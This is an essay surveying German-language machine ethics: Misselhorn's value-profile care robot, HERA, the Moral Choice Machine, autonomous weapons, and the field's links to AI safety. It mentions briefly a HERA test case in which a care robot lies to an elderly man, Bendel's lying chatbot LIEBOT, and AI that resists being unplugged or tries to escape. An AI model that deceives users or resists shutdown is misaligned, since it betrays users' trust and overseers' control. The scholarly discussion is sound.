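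A bottom-up system might be a neural network that developers train on human moral judgments. This fits moral particularism, the view that morality does not consist in applying strict principles. Misselhorn objects that it is hard to tell when such a system has learned morality, predict what it will do, or reconstruct why it did it. She would confine bottom-up systems to strictly controlled laboratories. The makers of today's chatbots have not followed this restriction. For care, she prefers a hybrid system that learns how much weight its user gives to each value.

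She developed this choice through a critique of Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson. The Andersons had based their care software on duties that hold unless a weightier duty overrides them, an idea from the philosopher W. D. Ross. They used three duties from medical ethics: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. Misselhorn explains their scoring with the example of a patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, understands the consequences and risks only minor complications. A nurse can accept the refusal or keep trying to persuade the patient. Each option gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for strong fulfilment. The last two columns add up her scores, once with equal weights and once with autonomy counted double.

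| Option | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Equal weights | Autonomy doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Keep persuading | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The scores are the same in both calculations, but the recommendation changes with the weights. The Andersons relied on ethics experts for the right answers. Their program derived a principle from the answers to four of the 18 possible case profiles, and this principle gave the correct result in the other 14. They then used it in applications such as EthEl, which works out when the harm from a missed medicine is large enough to justify a reminder or a call to relatives or a medical service.

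Misselhorn finds three faults in this approach. It is unclear what makes someone an expert in ethics, since reasonable people disagree about values and it is the patient who has to live with the result. The three principles are also too coarse, because they do not separate bodily health from mental well-being and leave out dignity and privacy. Finally, the system applies the rule it learns to every patient, regardless of what that patient values. Its success on 14 cases shows only that the rule agrees with the experts, so it does not answer this last objection.

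Some old people have come to believe that they deserve little, and a robot that simply obeyed them would confirm that belief. Philosophers call wishes shaped by such beliefs adaptive preferences. Misselhorn therefore takes the fixed values of her hybrid from Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, which lists what human beings need for a good life and have a moral claim to. These include life, bodily health and integrity, the use of one's senses and mind, and the chance to form one's own idea of the good. All of these values always count, and the user determines how much weight each one gets.

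Her plan has four steps:

1. Researchers interview people in need of care to find out which values matter to them, and discuss the results in focus groups with ethicists to detect adaptive preferences.
2. They turn the values into everyday scenarios in which two or more of them conflict.
3. Programmers translate the scenarios into algorithms, so that the system can recognise a user's moral value profile, meaning which values the user holds and how the user ranks them.
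4. In a training phase, the user chooses between options in the scenarios and the system builds the profile, which it goes on correcting as the user judges its decisions.

If the system detects that a user has not moved for an hour, its response depends on how that user ranks health, autonomy and privacy. For a woman who is afraid of lying helpless after a fall and ranks health above the other two, it might speak up at once and call a medical service if she does not answer. For a man who hates being fussed over and ranks autonomy first and health last, it might wait longer, begin with a quiet tone and keep the data about his condition in the house. Misselhorn specifies only that the system should intervene less obtrusively for someone like him, and leaves the waiting times and signals to the designers.

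The man wants the robot to leave him in peace while he dozes, but that does not mean he wants to be left unconscious after a stroke. His profile records how he weighs an interruption against a risk, but the system still has to estimate the risk. If it cannot distinguish sleep from unconsciousness, it may fatally delay help even when the profile is correct. The designers would have to decide how long even the most independent user may lie still before the system calls for help.

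Misselhorn proposed a design without a prototype or a trial with users, and wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet implemented such an approach. CARE-MOMO, the robot with sliders from Bendel's group, is simpler because users set its behaviour directly, but they have to know in advance which settings they want. Misselhorn's training scenarios could remove that requirement if people's choices in imagined situations predict what they want in real ones.

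### The moral avatar

In her 2024 paper, Misselhorn calls such a system a "moral avatar", an extension of the user's moral character. She contrasts it with the Utilibot, a robot that Christopher Cloos proposed in 2005. The Utilibot would monitor pulse, blood pressure and other signs and choose whatever best served the user's health and well-being. Misselhorn objects that its design leaves out the question of privacy. A moral avatar could rank privacy above health if its user did, and might work without an internet connection if the user wanted that.

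The paper adds that users must be able to override the system's decisions at any point. This is Misselhorn's main answer to the charge that people give up part of their autonomy when they delegate moral decisions. She also argues that the avatar decides only where users cannot do so themselves, and that working through the scenarios exercises their moral judgment. A system that inferred users' values from their behaviour would be more convenient, but it might violate their privacy. The override is a good safeguard against nagging and unwanted reminders, but it helps the man in the armchair least, because he cannot use it if he really is unconscious.

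Some care ethicists reject the aim itself. They argue that care rests on dependence and vulnerability, so people who cling to their independence misunderstand what matters in care. Misselhorn finds this patronising because it dismisses what these people say they want. Her objection is persuasive as long as they choose freely, but someone who accepts a robot because no human carer is available has little choice. She partly concedes this, as she thinks nobody should have to use a care robot and proposes letting more care workers migrate to the countries that need them.

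The design suits only people who are physically frail but mentally clear and live at home, and each system serves one person. It is unsuitable for people with dementia and for care homes. Misselhorn also rejects applying the idea to self-driving cars, because a car endangers people who never agreed to its owner's values.

### Three guidelines, applied to cars and weapons

Misselhorn condenses her conclusions into three guidelines. Moral machines should promote human autonomy and not interfere with it. Artificial systems should not decide whether humans live or die. Humans must always take responsibility in a substantial sense.

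The care system meets the guideline on autonomy almost by definition. It less clearly complies with the ban on life-and-death decisions, because how long it waits before calling an ambulance can decide whether someone survives. The ban makes more sense if it applies to machines that select a person to be harmed, which is how Misselhorn uses it against cars and weapons.

Developers would have to write cost functions to optimise the outcome of an unavoidable crash. These formulas assign a number to each possible harm and so determine whom the car hits. Misselhorn compares this to defining legitimate targets. Some people reply that such crashes will almost never happen. Misselhorn answers in her book that ethics often deals with unlikely cases, such as nuclear disasters, because they test principles that nobody would question in ordinary life. This is a good reason to discuss the dilemmas, but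 it is weaker as an argument for keeping the cars off the road if they turn out to prevent many ordinary accidents.

The German ethics commission on automated driving was less strict than Misselhorn. According to the editorial in APuZ, its theses of June 2017 prohibit rating possible victims of an unavoidable accident by personal features such as age or sex, but state that programming cars in general to reduce the number of people injured may be defensible. The commission shared Bendel's objection to rating people but was more open to counting them. One argument for this position is that a general rule, adopted before anyone knows who will be in which accident, lowers the risk for everybody. But a car that follows the rule may still steer towards one pedestrian to spare three, and on a strict reading Misselhorn's second guideline forbids that. Her comparison with weapons goes too far in one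 respect, since a weapon exists to hit someone and a car does not, but she is right that in both cases people decide beforehand whom a machine may hit.

With weapons, the guideline on responsibility matters most. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons can create a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no human meets the conditions for being held responsible. In Misselhorn's reconstruction, this happens when a weapon kills in breach of the laws of war, but nobody programmed or used it with that intention, could foresee the breach, or had control once the operation had begun. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong even if they break the law less often than soldiers do, because someone must always be answerable for a killing.

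The gap may be narrower than he suggests. Misselhorn herself holds that people can be responsible for consequences they merely accepted or could have found out about. A commander who sends out a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour has arguably accepted some unlawful deaths, even without foreseeing any particular one. The commander would then be answerable for recklessness, though perhaps not for the killing itself.

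Keeping a human supervisor only partly closes the responsibility gap. Misselhorn doubts that people can stay attentive for hours and then intervene within seconds. They also often depend on the machine for information, so they have little basis for disagreeing with it. She considers it unfair to hold a user who presses a button fully responsible when the programmers' algorithms largely determine what happens next.

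Her other arguments against autonomous weapons would apply even if someone were always answerable. The political scientist Alex Leveringhaus points out that a soldier can decide, out of pity or remorse, not to shoot, and he regards this freedom as valuable in itself. Soldiers have reportedly spared naked enemies whom the laws of war allowed them to shoot. Misselhorn adds that the argument would fail if soldiers had a moral duty to kill, because mercy would then be out of place. She thinks the American roboticist Ronald Arkin tacitly assumes such a duty in his design for an ethical weapon, which may fire only when it is obliged to. Arkin derives the obligation from military necessity, which he divides into five degrees, but Misselhorn argues that a matter of degree cannot support a strict duty. In her view, war at most permits killing, so people should keep the option of refraining. She does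 see one possible military use for machine ethics, in software that warns soldiers when a planned operation may break international law and leaves the decision to them.

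## How the field related to English-language machine ethics and AI safety

Arkin's weapon was one of many American designs on which German-language authors tested their views. They took their scale of moral agents from Moor and their three methods of construction from Wallach and Allen, and Misselhorn developed her care system in critical response to the Andersons' work. "Artificial morality", her name for the technical project, had appeared in the title of a 2005 article by Allen, Iva Smit and Wallach. The German-language authors also wrote for English-speaking readers. Bendel presented his machines at the AAAI spring symposia, and Misselhorn published her design in English. The German-language field clearly drew on English-language work, but how much it influenced that work in return is much less clear.

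### Who took notice of whom

Some American researchers wrote for the *Handbuch*. Bertram Malle of Brown University and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University contributed a framework they had already published in the United States. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) argued that any robot that works with, looks after or helps people needs moral competence. They divided human moral competence into four components, including moral decision-making and a system of norms.

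In their *Handbuch* chapter, *Learning How to Behave* (2019), Malle and Scheutz list five things a robot needs: moral norms, a moral vocabulary, and the ability to use these to judge, act and communicate. Communication includes explaining its own violations, whether by justifying them, apologising or saying that it will do better. Malle and Scheutz want the robot itself to be able to give its reasons, whereas Bendel's annotated decision trees contain the reasons in a diagram for designers to read.

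They also consider it impossible to program the whole network of human norms in advance, so they argue that robots need algorithms to learn the norms of the place where they work and keep them up to date. This argument appeared in a handbook whose editor was known for hand-written rules.

The best evidence of the attention German-language work received in English-language research is *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey by five researchers at the University of Zürich, the city where Bendel is based. They searched eight library databases for English terms such as "machine ethics" and "artificial morality" combined with "implementation", followed up related work, and arrived at 49 papers describing 48 machines. None of the machines is Bendel's. The survey's introduction cites the *Handbuch* as an example of theoretical essays on what a machine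 can or should do. Its reference list has no entry under Misselhorn or Loh.

Tolmeijer and colleagues excluded work that studies unethical behaviour in order to explore ethics, such as "a lying program", which would have ruled out LIEBOT. They give no reason that applies as plainly to GOODBOT or LADYBIRD. Language may explain part of the omission, since Bendel's *Handbuch* chapters on those two are in German, but he had also described LADYBIRD and its decision tree in English. The survey also required a system to be explicitly sensitive to ethical variables, in Moor's sense, and a robot with a fixed instruction to stop for ladybirds might fail that test. Two other *Handbuch* contributors, Scheutz and Pereira, are among the builders of the 48 machines in the survey, and they had published that work in English.

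Bendel's prototypes were similar to the machines in this survey. More than half of the papers reported no evaluation of the machine or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. Fewer than 17 per cent of the machines let the user give feedback, and only about one in five had a user interface. The survey found no benchmarks and no agreement on what counts as correct output. It describes the field as separate groups of researchers who confirm one another's assumptions and seldom talk to outsiders.

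Tolmeijer and colleagues also complain that almost all the systems assume users cannot influence the result. Bendel's morality menu was meant to give users that influence. In 2020 one of his students, Simon Giller, extended the idea in a bachelor's thesis on a "morality markup language", a standard format for writing down moral rules and transferring them to different machines. Researchers in the same region had identified the same gap at about the same time, but readers of the survey would not have learned that anyone was working on it.

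### Two systems from German universities

Germany also had technical projects in machine ethics that published in English from the start. One was HERA, a software library that Felix Lindner and Bernhard Nebel of the University of Freiburg wrote with Martin Mose Bentzen of the Technical University of Denmark. It is among the survey's 48 machines. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) argues for giving a robot several moral principles instead of one. If the principles agree on an action, more people are likely to accept it, and if they disagree, the robot can pause and ask a human.

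A user of HERA describes a situation as a network of causes. The user lists the possible actions and their consequences, specifies what causes what, assigns each consequence a positive or negative number, and records what the agent intends. The program then applies three principles. The utilitarian principle permits only the option with the highest total. The Pareto principle forbids an option if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The principle of double effect permits harm as an unintended side effect of a greater good, but never as a means to it.

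One of the test cases concerns a care robot that has to get an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise. It tells him falsely that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails. The lie causes a false belief, worth −1, which motivates Mr Smith to exercise, which makes him healthy, worth +5. Lying therefore scores 4, whereas staying honest leaves him unhealthy, at −5. The other cases are the trolley problem and an overloaded boat that will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. HERA's verdicts were as follows:

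| Case and action | Utilitarian principle | Double effect | Pareto principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley: throw the switch | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Trolley: do nothing | Forbidden | Not applicable | Permitted |
| Boat: throw the person overboard | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Boat: do nothing | Forbidden | Not applicable | Forbidden |
| Care robot: lie | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
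| Care robot: do not lie | Forbidden | Not applicable | Permitted |

The principle of double effect forbids the lie because Mr Smith's false belief is the means by which he becomes healthy. More surprisingly, it permits throwing a person out of the boat. In the model, the throwing keeps the boat afloat and the person's death contributes nothing to the rescue, so the death counts as a side effect. Many people would still say that the crew uses the victim as a means. They would have to change either the principle or the description of the case, since the program applied the principle correctly to that description.

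HERA works at a more general level than LADYBIRD, the robot vacuum cleaner. LADYBIRD's designers wrote down each verdict, whereas HERA derives its verdicts and can explain them through IMMANUEL, a robot with a head and upper body. But people still have to supply the numbers, causes and intentions, which a robot in Mr Smith's living room would have to work out for itself.

The Moral Choice Machine from the Technical University of Darmstadt avoids hand-written values by extracting them from text. Sophie Jentzsch, Patrick Schramowski, Kristian Kersting and colleagues introduced it in 2019. It relies on sentence embeddings, which represent each sentence as a list of numbers so that sentences with related meanings lie close together. The researchers put an action into a question such as "Should I kill people?" and measured how close the question lay to a "yes" answer and to a "no" answer. The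 score is the difference between the two:

score = cos(question, "yes" answer) − cos(question, "no" answer)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is higher when two lists of numbers point more closely in the same direction. A positive score means the texts associate the action more with "yes". The researchers averaged the scores over ten differently worded questions. The machine rated killing people as wrong and killing time as acceptable, and it favoured helping in general but not helping a thief.

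In a follow-up, *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues replaced the original language model with a newer one based on Google's BERT. They compared the scores for a set of verbs with a second measure of how strongly each verb is associated with positive and negative words. The correlation rose from 0.73 to 0.88. They concluded that better language models also represent moral values more accurately. However, both measures come from patterns in text, so the correlation shows that they are consistent with each other, but not whether the judgments are right.

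The same kind of text also contains prejudices, such as the idea that women are less qualified for prestigious professions. A later article, *The Moral Choice Machine* (2020), suggests removing gender stereotypes from the embedding while keeping desirable choices such as not killing people. Somebody then has to decide which associations are prejudices and which are morals, because this can't be determined from the text.

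Schramowski and colleagues mention machine ethics in their introduction, citing works that include one by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and one by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. All five write about AI safety, so this German group already associated the term "machine ethics" with a different literature.

### The question AI safety asked

Bendel asked which rule a vacuum cleaner should follow when it meets a ladybird, while AI safety researchers wanted to know how to keep a very capable system, perhaps one far more intelligent than its makers, from causing a catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued that machine ethics did not help with this problem in his 2013 paper *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach*. He considered it misguided to let machines make ethical decisions or to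 give them rights. He challenged researchers to develop systems that can prove they are safe even under recursive self-improvement, the process of making themselves more capable.

His demand would be excessive for a simple moral machine. A designer can check a tree of twenty questions by hand, and the result remains valid because the robot cannot change the tree. If a system rewrites its own program, an earlier check may no longer apply. Even morally sound rules that are adequate for the first kind of machine could therefore fail for the second.

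But a proof of safety does not remove the moral question. As Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, proofs about ethical machines assume that a correct and widely accepted specification already exists. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), by Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, rejects proposals to limit the harm from AI by constraining its behaviour, and argues that safety engineering should aim to maximise what humans value. This leads to the same difficulty, because engineers would need to know what humans value and how to combine the values of people who disagree. Misselhorn's interviews and training scenarios were an attempt to find out what each individual user values.

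Other writers on advanced AI kept the term "machine ethics", which Yampolskiy attacked. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) used it for the problem of giving good values to an AI that rapidly improves itself. They recommended starting from ideal preference theories, which define value by what people would want under ideal conditions, such as being fully informed. Moor co-edited the volume that included their chapter.

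German readers could also find the safety debate in their own language. In 2015 Adriano Mannino, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and others published a German discussion paper on the risks of AI. Coverage in the 2018 issue of APuZ that carried Misselhorn's and Bendel's essays was mostly dismissive. Christoph Kehl of the Bundestag's office of technology assessment wrote there that, given the state of service robotics, a machine takeover was science fiction. Robots still struggled to recognise and grasp household objects. After almost twenty years of development, the makers of one well-known care robot, the Care-O-bot, were marketing it mainly for other jobs, such as guiding customers through shops. Kehl thought people could only speculate about whether AI would ever match human intelligence.

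In the same issue, the computer scientist Raúl Rojas said robots would certainly not become cleverer than people this century. He quoted the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse's advice to pull the plug if computers get too cheeky. The writer Thea Dorn, interviewed with him, was less relaxed and suggested an international body to watch over AI, like the one for atomic energy.

Kehl was right about the care robots of 2018, and his caution helped direct attention to problems that nursing homes actually had. His argument was weak when applied to AI in general, because a system can be powerful without being able to pick up a cup. Language models, which advanced fastest in the following years, do not handle physical objects. Zuse's advice to pull the plug has a similar limit. It works for a machine that does not understand what the plug is for, but AI safety researchers worry about machines that understand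 what unplugging them would do.

Bendel's own precaution was similarly simple. According to *Moral and Immoral Machines*, a post on his group's work, he builds both moral and immoral machines but keeps the immoral ones in his laboratory. This was reasonable for LIEBOT because it could only produce false sentences for whoever chatted with it. A system that could look for a way to escape would need much more elaborate precautions.

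Misselhorn objects to the idea that the purpose of moral machines is simply to prevent harm to people, because safety is only one of several moral values. A care robot that avoided every health risk would override its user's autonomy. This is a good argument against the Utilibot, but not against Yampolskiy, who could agree that a safe machine may still be a bad carer and reply that an unsafe one, if it is powerful enough, would kill everyone.

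### Machines that learn their conduct

Today's language models learn how to behave mainly in training. Developers first train them on enormous amounts of text, as was done for the Moral Choice Machine's embeddings, and then train them further to behave well. This is broadly the bottom-up approach that Misselhorn wanted to confine to laboratories.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also warned that a machine that learns from examples may learn the wrong rules, or fail in cases its training data did not cover. In their survey, only about 10 per cent of authors relied on learning alone.

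Bendel responded to language models with what he calls moral prompt engineering, in which the designer gives a trained model moral instructions in ordinary language without changing the model itself. The post *Towards Moral Prompt Engineering* (2024) reports on a thesis by Myriam Rellstab at the FHNW, who was adapting OpenAI's GPT-4o for classroom use. At Bendel's suggestion, she collected netiquettes, which are rules for polite behaviour online, and gave them to the chatbot as documents. The post compares the process to turning a tiger into a house cat. OpenAI had already restrained GPT-4o's behaviour, partly through training on human feedback, whereas users of some open models would have to start with a less restrained model.

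The method reverses the order of Misselhorn's hybrid, since a prompt adds rules to a machine that has already learned how to behave from other sources. It is quick and inexpensive, and a teacher can read and change the rules. But unlike the branches of LADYBIRD's tree, the rules do not determine the output, because the model has to interpret them and may fail to follow them. The post acknowledges this in its warning that house tigers can still hiss and scratch.

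It also remarks that machine ethics, which people often dismissed as a curiosity ten years earlier, had become part of everyday business. Companies do now face the task, since every company that releases a chatbot has to decide how the chatbot should behave, but this does not show that they learned anything from the German-language field.
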